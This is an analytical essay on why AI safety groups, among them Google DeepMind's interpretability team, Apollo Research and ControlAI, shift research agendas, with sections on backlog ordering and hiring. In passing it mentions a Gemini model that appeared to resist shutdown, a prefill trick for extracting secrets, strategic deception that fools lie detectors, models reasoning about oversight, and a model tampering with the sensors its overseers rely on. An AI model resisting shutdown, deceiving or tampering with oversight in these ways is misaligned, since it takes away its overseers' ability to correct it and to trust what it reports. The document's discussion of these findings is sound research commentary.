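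The work no longer has to involve a model's internals. For example, when a Gemini model seemed to resist being shut down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that the behaviour came from confusion over conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

One critic objected that nobody can say in advance how an important discovery will matter. Newton, the critic argued, could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world, and would have got nowhere by considering only plans likely to work within ten years. The team had addressed a similar objection in its announcement. It agreed that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that part of the field should do it, and said its own members disagreed about how much priority to give it. But the team thought that researchers' tastes had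 already given the field too much curiosity-driven science, so the next person to join should lean towards practical problems.

The same critic worried that pragmatic work could drift too. A project might begin by trying to stop models from behaving differently when tested, and end up producing evidence to persuade politicians. A defender of incremental research answered that it produces most progress. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a particular project will keep to its original aim.

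The two sides also disagreed about how much today's models can reveal about later ones. Researchers can get some models to give away a secret by writing the first words of the answer, but a more capable model might anticipate the trick. The objector therefore preferred to experiment on models that researchers had deliberately made aware of it. Nanda's side accepted this for narrow questions, but doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial cases would find much that carried over to real ones. The team itself warned about proxy tasks, because a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score perfectly and miss any strategic deception.

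This was a revision, and the autoencoder results give it a better basis than most. The team made a prediction that could have come true, and would presumably have carried on with the technique if it had. The Sonnet case is weaker evidence, because it is one success at another company and the team said its view did not depend on it. The evidence also does not fully support the conclusion, because autoencoders are only one technique and the team accepted that more ambitious goals might still be achievable with enough time and investment.

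However, the team did not publish a condition for giving up beforehand, and its condition for returning favours work that shows results quickly. It would welcome a complex method that did verifiably better on its proxy tasks, but a project that would succeed in its third year might have nothing to show on any task after two weeks. The team allows more time for research that is slow by nature, but believes that researchers more often persist too long than stop too early.

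The public account presents the decision as the team's own and leaves open whether anyone more senior had to approve it. The team denied that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google and pointed out that people outside AI companies had argued for the same approach. It wanted reverse-engineering to continue as one line of research among many but had no plan for who would pursue it.

### Daniel Tan's reasons for leaving

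A year earlier, a junior researcher had given similar reasons for a similar move. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) complained that researchers could not agree on what the basic units inside a model were. Tan also argued that if their methods worked well, they would already have mapped many interesting mechanisms in medium-sized open models, but the best example was still IOI, an account of how a small model works out which name should come next in a sentence.

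Tan had tried to do better for about six months, partly in a training programme under Nanda. One project extended existing methods for tracing a model's mechanisms and gave middling results. Another looked for the mechanism behind refusals in a small Google model and found little of interest. Tan admitted that these findings "weren't very good" and had done little to change specific beliefs about the field. They mainly strengthened Tan's sense that the inside of a model is messy.

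The essay also gives reasons unrelated to the evidence. Tan listed a lack of good mentoring and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, and named motivation as the biggest problem. Tan did not like working on fundamental methods. Others were growing more optimistic about the field, and Tan acknowledged feeling conflicted about leaving just as it was about to get interesting.

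Better evidence might therefore not have persuaded Tan to stay. Disliking a subject is a fair reason for a person to choose other work, since they would probably do it badly, but it would be a poor reason for an organisation to drop an agenda. A manager who hears an account like this from a member of staff should separate what they learn about the agenda from what they learn about the person.

Tan announced the move before starting the new work with the researcher Owain Evans in January 2025. In the essay, Tan praises Evans's research as a model of the better approach, and includes some examples by other people to avoid a charge of bias. The essay also lists results that would revive Tan's interest, such as training models to be interpretable from the start, or autoencoders that reveal simple mechanisms. Many organisations publish less than this when they change direction.

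A funder shouldn't count Tan's account and the DeepMind team's as two independent findings, because Tan had trained under Nanda, and Tan and the team were disappointed by much the same technique.

### What happened to Apollo's interpretability team

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, moved from interpretability towards evaluations, a change that is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, the page for a $1,535,480 grant in June 2023, described a new organisation that would study how to evaluate models, "with a focus on interpretability" and on detecting deception. That August, *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* said that Apollo would use interpretability tools in its evaluations, because examining a model's internals as well as its behaviour gives stronger assurance than examining behaviour alone.

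In its *18-month update* (December 2024), Apollo Research called itself an evaluation organisation but still planned to expand its interpretability team. The team was developing a way to split a model's parameters (the numbers set by training) into small parts that each do one job. Apollo argued that the field needed a group outside the big AI companies to improve and criticise interpretability methods, and it wanted to become that group. It was looking for a large funder to support this, and was also still seeking long-term philanthropic commitments of at least a million a year. Its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

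Within about six months, Apollo's interpretability lead, Lee Sharkey, had left with two colleagues for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The main first-hand explanation is a short passage in a podcast interview with Sharkey, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. Apollo had decided it was probably better to "double down on the evals side", which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch", though Sharkey said everyone agreed with the decision. He also agreed with the interviewer that access to private money for compute would help the work at Goodfire.

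Apollo made this decision deliberately, apparently by consensus. But Sharkey mentioned no evidence that had changed since December, and no result that would have led Apollo to keep the team. The large funder may never have appeared, which would explain much of the decision, but neither Sharkey nor Apollo seems to have said so publicly. Sharkey was not a neutral witness, having introduced Goodfire's founders to each other and then gone to work there.

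The abandoned research did unusually well. Sharkey's list of publications shows the parameter work continuing, with a paper in June 2025 and another in May 2026. Not all of Apollo's interpretability researchers moved to Goodfire. Apollo Research's job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* names Nix Goldowsky-Dill, a co-author of earlier Apollo interpretability papers, as a member of the evaluations team. The change therefore involved both people leaving Apollo and people switching to evaluations.

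The reason Apollo Research gave in 2023 for having an interpretability team still applies. If studying internals and behaviour together gives stronger assurance than studying behaviour alone, an organisation that stops studying internals should explain why it no longer needs to. The history and staff categories on Apollo's current website don't mention interpretability.

Apollo Research explained a later change much better, in terms specific enough for a funder to dispute. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that evaluations had become its second priority, behind what it calls the science of scheming, the study of whether and how future models will come to pursue hidden aims. Apollo's reason was that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It also reported that models in training had begun to reason about oversight unprompted, which gave researchers natural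 examples to study. It set out questions that could be answered either way, including whether misalignment gets worse as models train on longer tasks.

Apollo's finances were also changing. In January, Apollo Research (2026) had announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, because demand for its research and evaluations was growing. It reserved some board seats for directors with a special mandate to put the mission first. The change to a public benefit corporation can't explain a split that took place the year before, though the same demand may already have existed then.

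### ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes

ControlAI campaigns on AI policy, so its mandate is more about advocacy than research. In 2023 it ran the *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, and listed as one of its achievements a speech in which the British prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk. It then opposed exemptions for large general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. From December 2023 to June 2024 it campaigned to ban deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or voices of people who did not consent to them.

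ControlAI's case at the time was about the harm that deepfakes do. Its *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) cited a rise of more than 400% in sexual deepfakes and 3,000% in deepfake fraud from 2022 to 2023. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in the ControlAI policy paper *Combatting deepfakes*, added voter manipulation and threats to national security. In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI said it wanted to hold to account those who produce the technology as well as those who post the material.

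Rules of that kind would apply to some AI developers, so they could have served as a precedent for wider regulation, but ControlAI doesn't seem to have presented them that way. Its own record of the campaign, *Campaign against Deepfakes*, lists the support of 64 British legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft laws for two countries and a coalition drawn mainly from outside the field of AI risk, but doesn't describe any of this as a step towards something larger. The page *Combatting Deepfakes* from the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the campaign, also gives the harms of deepfakes as the reason for acting.

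A member of ControlAI later wrote that the organisation had begun with short-lived campaigns, including this one, to get its funding started. That is compatible with a sincere dislike of deepfakes, but it is a different reason. Choosing campaigns to bring in funding also resembles the dependence on outside money that theories of mission drift describe. The public record doesn't show who chose the subject or what would have led ControlAI to choose another.

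The narrowing did not last. ControlAI dates the start of its *Superintelligence Campaign* to June 2024, the month the deepfake campaign ended, and since March 2025 it has promoted *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which aims to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people. If someone defended the deepfake campaign as groundwork for this, a funder could check how many of the 64 legislators went on to back the later campaigns. A large overlap would give the defence some support, although it would not prove that ControlAI had planned it that way.

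### Wentworth's argument that the field selects for easy problems

The DeepMind team, Tan and Apollo's leaders each had their own reasons, but they all moved towards work that gives results sooner. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth had already offered an explanation that would cover the whole field. He compared most AI safety researchers to a drunk who has lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is.

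Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides for a human judge. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. Funders can count Bob's results much more easily than they can judge whether they matter.

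Selection can shift a field toward easy problems even if nobody behaves badly or misjudges their own progress. In an invented example, 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year 60% of the first group leave their problem or lose their funding, compared with 20% of the second. After two years, 8 people are still working on hard problems (50 × 0.4 × 0.4) and 32 on easy ones (50 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the share working on easy problems has risen from 50% to 80%. The arithmetic would be the same if the easy problems were the important ones, which Wentworth accepted was possible under this model.

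Companies can select among theories in a similar way. In another of Wentworth's stories, the head of an AI company consults two safety thinkers. One believes that safety is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI, while the other's views are just about compatible with it. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views that favours racing even more.

Wentworth's example of individual avoidance is Carol, who also starts on latent knowledge. She notices that a model might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would deprive them of the feedback they need to find and correct problems. She wonders for a few seconds whether people could manage without trusting the sensors, can't see where to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by assuming the difficulty away, calling the easier work marginal progress or expecting future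 AI to finish the job. Most often, according to Wentworth, she never thinks about the problem again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Alice and Carol each have a new topic and a plausible reason for it, but only Alice has tried to solve the hard problem. She has spent months on it and can explain where her attempts failed. A manager can therefore tell such cases apart by asking a researcher who is switching to write up what failed. A funder who wants to keep people like Alice on a hard problem can pay for careful negative results, but Carol needs an idea of where to start, which money alone won't provide.

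Wentworth proposed recruiting people who can see where to start, which usually takes about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. Wentworth blamed the shortage of such people on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These clubs had been the main source of recruits and, in Wentworth's view, attracted fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates.

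### The replies to Wentworth

A later review of Wentworth's essay argued that much of this supposed searching under the streetlight is "correct prioritization by tractability". If two problems matter equally and researchers can make progress on only one, they should work on that one. The reviewer accepted that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy, but attributed most of the essay to a difference in taste between someone who likes physics-style theory and a field where most people don't. The reviewer added that bad incentives produce a lot of poor work in many fields, and that a few people do good work anyway.

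The number of people already working on a problem matters as well as its tractability. One theorist who thought mainstream safety work valuable still argued that an extra researcher would achieve more on foundations, because so few people work on them. Both sides can therefore agree that the easier problems are worth solving but disagree about what the next researcher should work on.

The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about facts that anyone could check, such as the technical background of scholars at MATS, the training programme that Tan attended. The review gave no figures, but MATS presumably has records of its entrants' degrees and research experience that could settle the matter. If Wentworth is wrong about the recruits, the proposal to recruit physicists would lose much of its point, but the selection argument would still hold because it applies to people of any ability.

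The reviewer also replied that the field has grown every year, including in agent foundations. The conference figures described earlier support this only slightly, since the number of agent foundations papers barely rose while their share of safety papers fell sharply. Wentworth would expect that fall in share, but it would also have happened if people had sensibly moved to areas where they could make progress.

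Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but disliked the idea that everyone must face one given problem, because well-developed curiosity can also lead to good alignment work. The DeepMind team would disagree with both of them, since it thought researchers' tastes pull them towards deep, satisfying questions and away from practical ones, almost the reverse of Wentworth's complaint. Both sides were describing the field from experience, without a survey, so neither impression should carry much weight alone.

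### Evidence that would tell the two readings apart

Better evidence could come from checking whether later work on hard problems uses the results from tractable ones, as it should if researchers are right to start there. Someone could test the deception-detection methods published in 2024 on newer models with planted hidden aims, including models given information about the methods. Bob would look sensible if most still worked, but Wentworth would have the better explanation if researchers kept publishing papers and the methods failed whenever models improved.

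Another useful test is whether researchers return to a hard problem when it becomes easier. Those who left only because they couldn't make progress should come back when a new tool or a more capable model makes progress possible. Apollo's reasons for its 2026 change fit this pattern, since it turned to questions about future models once it had natural examples to study. If hardly anyone returns to a problem after it becomes easier, its difficulty was probably not why they left.

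A team can collect some of this evidence about itself. Before choosing a project, each researcher writes down how much success would matter and how likely it is, both for the project they would leave and for the one they prefer. The team keeps these estimates and asks again a year later. A researcher who prioritises by tractability can say both times that the old problem is very important but nearly hopeless, while one who is rationalising will tend to decide after the move that it never mattered much. Honest researchers do sometimes learn that a problem is unimportant, so anyone who lowers their estimate should explain what they learned.

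The most direct test would be to change the incentives. A funder could offer three-year grants for hard problems, assign them by lottery among qualified applicants, and judge the holders on how clearly they report their attempts. If far more of the winners than the losers were still working on their problem after three years, pressure from funders would explain much of the movement. If the winners left anyway, with detailed accounts of approaches that had failed, that would support the tractability reading. If they left with little to report, their case would be closer to Carol's.

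## Ordering the backlog so that short tasks do not displace the mandate

A team can neglect its main problem without giving it up. The core project stays in the backlog and everyone agrees it matters most, but it never starts because a shorter task always comes first. Wentworth's argument concerns a different failure, in which researchers give up hard problems for easier ones.

A team's backlog is the list of projects and requests waiting for its time. When there is more work than time, the order in which the team takes up the items determines which get done at all.

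### A twelve-week project and a stream of requests

Suppose a team works on one thing at a time. Its core interpretability project would take 12 weeks and is worth 30 points on whatever scale its leaders use to compare projects. Other departments send it requests, such as testing a model before a launch. Each takes 3 weeks and is worth 3 points, and another is always waiting.

If the team does the shortest item first, it completes eight requests in 24 weeks and earns 24 points. It would not start the core project however long it followed this rule. If it ranks items by value per week, the core project (30 ÷ 12 = 2.5) comes ahead of the requests (3 ÷ 3 = 1). The team finishes the project in week 12, then completes four requests, and earns 42 points.

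Shortest-first is a sensible rule for a different purpose, keeping the average wait down. If a team has one 12-week job, one 3-week job and nothing else coming, doing the short job first finishes them in weeks 3 and 15, an average of 9 weeks. Doing the long one first finishes them in weeks 12 and 15, an average of 13.5. Shortest-first delays the long job by only three weeks here, but if more 3-week jobs keep arriving, each one delays it by another three.

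Ranking by value per week can lead to the same neglect, because research projects often fail. If the core project has a chance p of succeeding and is worth nothing otherwise, its expected value per week is 30p ÷ 12, or 2.5p. That exceeds the requests' value of 1 per week only when p is above 0.4. A team that estimates p at 0.35 will therefore spend all 24 weeks on requests, just as it would under shortest-first, and can use the calculation to justify doing so. If the true chance was 0.6, doing the project first would have earned 30 points on average (30 × 0.6 + 12), 6 more than the requests alone.

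Nobody is likely to notice when a team underestimates a project's chance of success. An overconfident team finds out when the project fails, but if the team rejects a project because it estimates a 35% chance of success, there is never a result to check that estimate against. The low estimate may be honest caution, or it may come from people who would rather work on the requests.

A short trial makes the estimate of p matter less. Suppose the first 3 weeks of the core project would reveal whether it would work. If so, the team would carry on and earn 42 in total. If not, it would have 21 weeks left for seven requests, worth 21. The expected value exceeds 24 whenever p is above 1/7, or about 0.14. Real trials are less conclusive, so the threshold in practice lies between 0.14 and 0.4. Even so, if a team has rejected a project with a 35% chance of success, its manager can reasonably ask why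 nobody spent three weeks testing it.

### Radiologists who rearranged their queues

Skilled people tend to put short tasks first when they can choose. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by doctors at a company that reads X-rays and other scans for hospitals. The company assigned scans to doctors' queues at random and expected doctors to read them in order of arrival. Doctors departed from that order more than 42% of the time, according to Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage*, which reported on an earlier version of the study. They grouped similar cases together and pulled forward those they expected to finish quickly. Doctors rearranged their queues more as they gained experience. Similarly, experienced credit officers in microfinance made fewer of the small loans that took up their time.

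Random assignment helped the team separate the effect of rearranging the queue from the circumstances that prompt it. For example, a doctor might rearrange mostly on tiring days, and tiredness would then explain the slow reading. Because chance decided whether a queue contained a quick case or one like the last, the team could use these differences to estimate the effect of rearranging itself.

Rearranging their cases made doctors take an average of 13% longer per case, according to Quartz. In a passage Pearson quoted in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, the researchers calculated that the company could have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised its profits by 3% if doctors had kept to the order. Pulling quick cases forward slowed doctors the most. In one version of the analysis in Ibanez and colleagues' online appendix, a doctor with no experience took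 about 13% longer over a quick case pulled forward than over one that came up next. For a case like the previous one, the difference was about 7%. The slowdown shrank with experience but did not disappear.

Doctors read similar cases faster when the cases happened to arrive together, so repetition helps. The delay probably comes from searching the queue and choosing, which Ibanez told Quartz takes longer than people realise. A research manager might get the benefit of repetition without the delay by grouping requests in advance, for instance by scheduling all the tests that use the same software for the same fortnight.

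### Emergency doctors under load

Unlike the radiologists, who each had their own queue, doctors in a hospital emergency department choose from a shared one, so a patient whom one doctor passes over is left for a colleague. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020) used six years of records from one such department and found that doctors chose easier patients as their workload rose. This seemed to increase the number of patients they treated in a shift, but after the team adjusted for how complex the patients were, choosing easier patients was associated with treating fewer. Working on easy cases was also associated with less learning, in that doctors' treatment times improved less than they did with hard cases.

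An earlier version, KC and colleagues' 2017 working paper, covers over 90,000 visits across two years. Doctors cared for an average of 4.3 patients at a time, and each additional patient raised the odds of choosing an easy one next by 18%. If a doctor with four patients chose an easy one 18% of the time, the same doctor with eight patients would do so about 30% of the time. The half of doctors whose choices shifted most towards easy patients as their workload rose took 5.6% longer per patient than the other half, after adjusting for difficulty.

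The working paper's claim of a long-term effect rests on a comparison of two groups of doctors over the same two years, which can't rule out that slow doctors choose easy patients because they are slow. The published result on learning is closer to evidence of harm to later performance, though it is also a correlation from a single hospital. The Kenan Institute's *Institute Insights* describes the doctors as choosing among non-urgent patients, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would put off something critical.

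One of the paper's four authors was Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked in 2025 after accusations of data fabrication in at least four studies. Gino denies the accusations. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, reported that a judge ruled for Harvard that November on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit, without deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct. Gino then asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. The court has not yet issued a final judgment, and Harvard's defamation claim against Gino is pending. Chavez and Devine Guzmán mention papers from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. The 2020 paper appeared in a psychology journal, so the emergency department study is not among those mentioned.

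Gino's part of the study can be separated from the rest. Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about the data behind Gino's papers, published answers from the other three authors about this one. All three said that Gino did not help collect the hospital data, and Staats added that Gino did not analyse or review it either. Gino collected and analysed the data for the laboratory experiment, and the others never had the raw files. The site does not vet the answers it publishes, but these agree with one another.

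It therefore seems reasonable to keep the hospital findings and set the experiment aside. The experiment was the paper's main evidence about why busy people choose easy tasks, and the paper's explanation had already changed between versions. In 2017 the team attributed this preference to the good feeling of finishing something and found no support for a sense of progress, but in 2020 it attributed the preference to fatigue and a sense of progress. Without a reliable explanation, a manager can't tell whether rest, smaller milestones or a lighter load would help most.

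Chang and Obermeyer (2020), who are unconnected with Gino, found a similar pattern in *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*. They studied 294,915 visits to one academic hospital, where 62 doctors could choose their patients and had no financial reason to prefer any of them. The patients doctors saw at the end of a shift were on average 5.1 years younger than those they saw at the start, and had about half the odds of being in the two most urgent categories. Fatigue could explain this, but doctors near the end of a shift may also have good reason to avoid patients they would soon have to hand over.

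Chang and Obermeyer also examined the hours after midnight, when a single doctor had to see everyone. The differences between doctors in the kinds of patients they saw were no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence for taking away doctors' choice of patients, because the night sample was about a sixth as large. By a rough calculation, differences as big as the daytime ones would have given similar results in a sample of that size.

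### What carries over to research

These studies show which tasks doctors prefer when they can choose, but not that hard tasks go undone, since hospitals get to nearly every scan and patient eventually. For short tasks to displace the core project in the example, requests must also never run out, and the project must be able to wait indefinitely. Work can wait indefinitely more often in research than in medicine, because no patient is waiting for an interpretability result. If researchers share the doctors' preference, it could therefore do more damage.

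AI safety researchers may not share the radiologists' preference for short tasks. People who become researchers often enjoy long, difficult problems, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought this pulled its field away from practical work. Quartz also cautioned that the radiology results might look different for people who do more creative work. A study led by Marlo Raveendran and announced by UC Riverside (2021) suggests that managers should consider the type of task and how specialised their staff are before letting them choose their own work.

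The effects are certainly not the same size in research. A radiologist reads a scan in minutes, so the time spent choosing one adds up, but a team that takes a day to choose a 12-week project loses less than 2% of its time and may make a better choice as a result. Doctors also have a triage nurse's assessment of how serious each case is. Researchers have to guess how long a project will take and whether it will work, which makes it easier for them to rationalise a preference.

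Deadlines probably matter more in an office than in these hospitals. *Getting your team to do more than meet deadlines* (Giurge, Blank and colleagues, 2019) describes a "mere urgency" effect, in which people do whatever is easiest or due first, even if it is unimportant. The effect grows as people get busier, and important work without a deadline may never get done. The article is advice for managers, but it fits the interpretability team well, since every request comes with a launch date and the core project has none.

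### Reserving time for the core project

An organisation can protect the core project by setting aside part of the team's time for it. The table compares two sizes of reserve with the two ordering rules, assuming only one core project, which yields nothing until it is finished.

| Rule | Points after 24 weeks | Points after 48 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 24 | 48 |
| Highest value per week first | 42 | 66 |
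| Half the time reserved | 42 | 66 |
| A quarter of the time reserved | 18 | 66 |

Reserving half the time scores the same as ranking by value. The core result arrives in week 24 instead of week 12, and each request takes six weeks instead of three, but no department waits 12 weeks for the team to start its first request. Reserving a quarter leaves the project half finished after 24 weeks, with the lowest score in the table. Anyone who judged the reserve then would scrap it, though it catches up by week 48. A team that can protect only a little time should therefore pick a smaller project or agree to be judged later.

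Teams usually lose time reserved for the core project by giving it to other work and not making it up later, as when a launch manager needs one extra week. Monthly time records will show this loss if, for example, the plan allots half of people's time to the core project and the records add up to 30%. They won't show whether the reserved time was only scattered mornings in which people kept answering messages. Reserving whole weeks or particular people is safer. In a team of eight, two could handle all the requests for a month and then hand over to another two, although each new pair would need a few days to learn the testing software.

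### Limiting requests and deciding who may jump the queue

The organisation can instead limit how much other departments may ask for. With at most four requests in 24 weeks, the team in the example has 12 weeks for the core project and again earns 42. But if the limit counts requests, departments will tend to make each one bigger. Four requests of five weeks each would leave only four weeks for the core project. If the average length of requests rises, the organisation can limit weeks instead, which has the same effect as a reserve as long as requests never run out. Colleagues can also bypass the list by doing work as favours, and the team will then report more time on requests than the list accounts for.

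A strict limit can also exclude important work. In the example, a 3-week request should go ahead of the core project if it is worth more than 7.5 points, since it then yields more than 2.5 points a week. A test that might stop a dangerous release could be worth far more than that. Someone other than the launch managers therefore needs the authority to make exceptions, because launch managers have a strong incentive to call their own requests urgent.

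Any doctor at one hospital could mark a scan "STAT", meaning immediately, and doctors used the label so often that it no longer showed which scans were urgent, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *RadStream brings triage radiology*. A car crash victim could end up in the same pile as someone with six months of belly pain whose doctor wanted to go to lunch. The radiologists and a business school built a program that ordered cases by medical need. The system that grew out of it reportedly saved the equivalent of two full-time radiologists in a group of 29.

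No program can yet rank research requests this neatly, because their value is much more disputed than medical need. A head of research can instead limit each department to a fixed number of urgent requests a quarter. The limit is failing if departments keep getting extra ones or if the head of research approves every exception. It also takes up the head of research's time, and an urgent test may have to wait while that person is away. Based on the radiology researchers' advice in Entrepreneur's *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*, it would also be useful for people to record when and why they depart from the schedule, so that the organisation can test whether doing so helped.

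The order also depends on what the organisation counts. Shortest-first completes eight items in 24 weeks, while ranking by value completes five, so a manager who reports the number of completed items will look better under shortest-first, even though it is the worse rule. Something similar seems to happen in remote radiology, where a study that Radiology Business covered found that doctors appeared to put well-paid scans ahead of more urgent ones. The study linked this to an intense focus on a productivity measure that is also used to set payment.

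One proposed remedy, reported in Imaging Technology News, is to hide some of the quick, well-paid scans from radiologists while urgent ones are close to their deadlines. A research manager could hide new requests from researchers until the core project reaches a milestone. Radiologists would supposedly never notice, but researchers who talk to the launch team would find out about the requests, so the manager should tell them about the arrangement.

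### Setting a review date

A fixed review date gives the core project its own deadline. On that date the team's leaders check how much time the project received and what it found, and decide whether to continue. They should also reconsider the projects the team decided not to start, because otherwise nobody will correct an estimate that was too pessimistic. Preparing for the review might take a day or two. The larger drawback is the risk of stopping slow work too soon. With half its time reserved, the project in the example would be half finished at week 12 and might have no results yet.

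Busy teams will be tempted to postpone the review, but leaders can easily spot a postponement from the calendar. It is harder to tell when a review has become a formality. If six reviews in a row have approved every project, the leaders can ask someone outside the team to argue for stopping one of the projects. They can also ask what result would have changed the decision, as they would with any change of agenda.

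There doesn't seem to be a published trial of any of these rules in an AI safety organisation. An organisation with several teams could run its own by drawing lots to decide which teams reserve time in the first half of the year and which in the second, though with so few teams the result would be rough. A single team can check whether it has the problem by recording when each item arrived, its expected length, its estimated value and when work on it began. If short items start sooner after arriving than long ones with the same value per week, the team is ordering its work by length, whatever its official priorities are.

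## Hiring and assigning researchers: interests, prestige and mentors

Reserving half a team's time for its core project does little good if nobody on the team wants to work on it. An organisation's hiring decisions determine much of what it will work on, because researchers propose projects they know and like, and later sit on hiring panels.

A research interest is what someone would choose to work on if pay and resources were equal across topics. Employers can't observe it directly, because pay and resources are never equal. Candidates also pick up enthusiasms from people they admire and people who trained them.

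### What scientists want from a job

Economists use "taste for science" to mean a set of preferences that scientists are supposed to share: independence, publishing, recognition from peers and an interest in basic research. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering and found that those who preferred a job in industry had less of this taste than those who preferred a university. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to a finished product.

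If AI safety researchers sort themselves in the same way, a safety team inside a company will tend to recruit people who don't much mind testing models before a launch. The applicants' own preferences would then explain some of what looks like pressure from the company. The survey is from 2010, though, and some company safety teams now publish a lot, so the sorting may be weaker than it was.

Scientists also differ a great deal within industry in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked over 1,900 doctoral candidates to weigh jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid jobs that didn't. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay. Candidates wanted more money to give up publishing if they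 cared more about recognition or contributing to society, or if they thought themselves very able.

Researchers' reasons for wanting to publish also matter to an employer. In Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some respondents valued publications because they advance science, and others because they help a career. Sauermann and Roach tentatively suggested that those motivated by their careers may accept lower pay now but ask for more later, or leave. An AI safety organisation could have the same problem with a researcher who takes an interpretability post mainly because interpretability papers get noticed.

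Preferences also change after people are hired. Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, followed doctoral students at 39 American universities. Most wanted an academic research career at first. Of all the students, 55% stayed interested in one and 25% lost interest entirely. These students changed their minds about a career rather than a topic, but the finding is a reason to ask researchers every year, and not only at the interview, what they want to work on.

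### How staff become alike

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organisations fill up with similar people through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, staff choose applicants who resemble themselves, and those who turn out not to fit leave. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises the theory as holding that the attributes of an organisation's people determine how it behaves.

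In a hypothetical example, 100 people apply to a safety organisation, of whom 60 prefer to work on evaluations and 40 on interpretability. The hiring panel consists mostly of evaluators, who more easily see the merit in evaluations work. The panel hires one in ten of the applicants who prefer evaluations and one in twenty of those who prefer interpretability.

| Stage | Prefer evaluations | Prefer interpretability | Share preferring evaluations |
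|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Hired | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Still there after two years | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Only one person from each group left, but that was half of the interpretability researchers. Five in six of the new staff preferred evaluations, though nobody had decided that they should.

There is good evidence that people in the same organisation resemble one another. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared roughly 13,000 managers from 142 organisations and found that their personalities differed between organisations. However, a comparison at one point in time can't show people becoming more alike. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, followed organisations over time and separated the effects of attraction, selection and attrition. Selection did the most to make staff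 within an organisation similar, while attraction did the most to make organisations different from one another.

These studies measured personality, and the effect in the 2018 study was strongest for extraversion. Nobody seems to have run the same test on research interests. The effect could well be larger for interests, because a hiring panel will always ask candidates what they want to work on but would never ask whether they are extraverts. If so, the panel is the best place to intervene.

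Attraction is the weakest part of the theory. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA theory*, compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of other people looking for similar work, and with those of the companies' own staff and senior managers. The applicants' values resembled those of others in their line of work. After allowing for that, Billsberry found that their values were no closer to those of the company they had applied to than to those of any other. They seem to have chosen a type of work first and then looked for an employer.

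An employer with a clear mandate should find this result encouraging, because people who apply for interpretability jobs probably want to do interpretability. If the team moved to evaluations, they would presumably want to do interpretability somewhere else. But the result may not hold for the best-known employers, because some people certainly dream of working for a particular AI company, while few feel that way about a water company.

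Two of the earlier studies Billsberry reviewed bear on teams. In a study of 939 executives at American banks, those who differed most from the rest of the top team were the most likely to leave it. A study of 344 managers in four British organisations found differences between departments as well as between employers, which suggests that departments keep hiring people like those they already have. An organisation could therefore balance its agendas overall while its evaluations department hires only evaluators.

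Hiring for variety has drawbacks. Jackson and Chung's review of the evidence, most of it on differences such as age, sex, education and professional background, links mixed workforces with more conflict, less cohesion and higher turnover, but also with more innovation and better strategic decisions. The conflict may matter more for a team of eight with one project to finish, while an organisation that has to notice when its agenda is out of date has more use for people who disagree.

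### What earns standing in AI safety

Many scientists want recognition from their peers, and AI safety researchers get it partly from places that other sciences don't have. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who learns from this community both which careers are worth having and which research is worth reading. The student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings.

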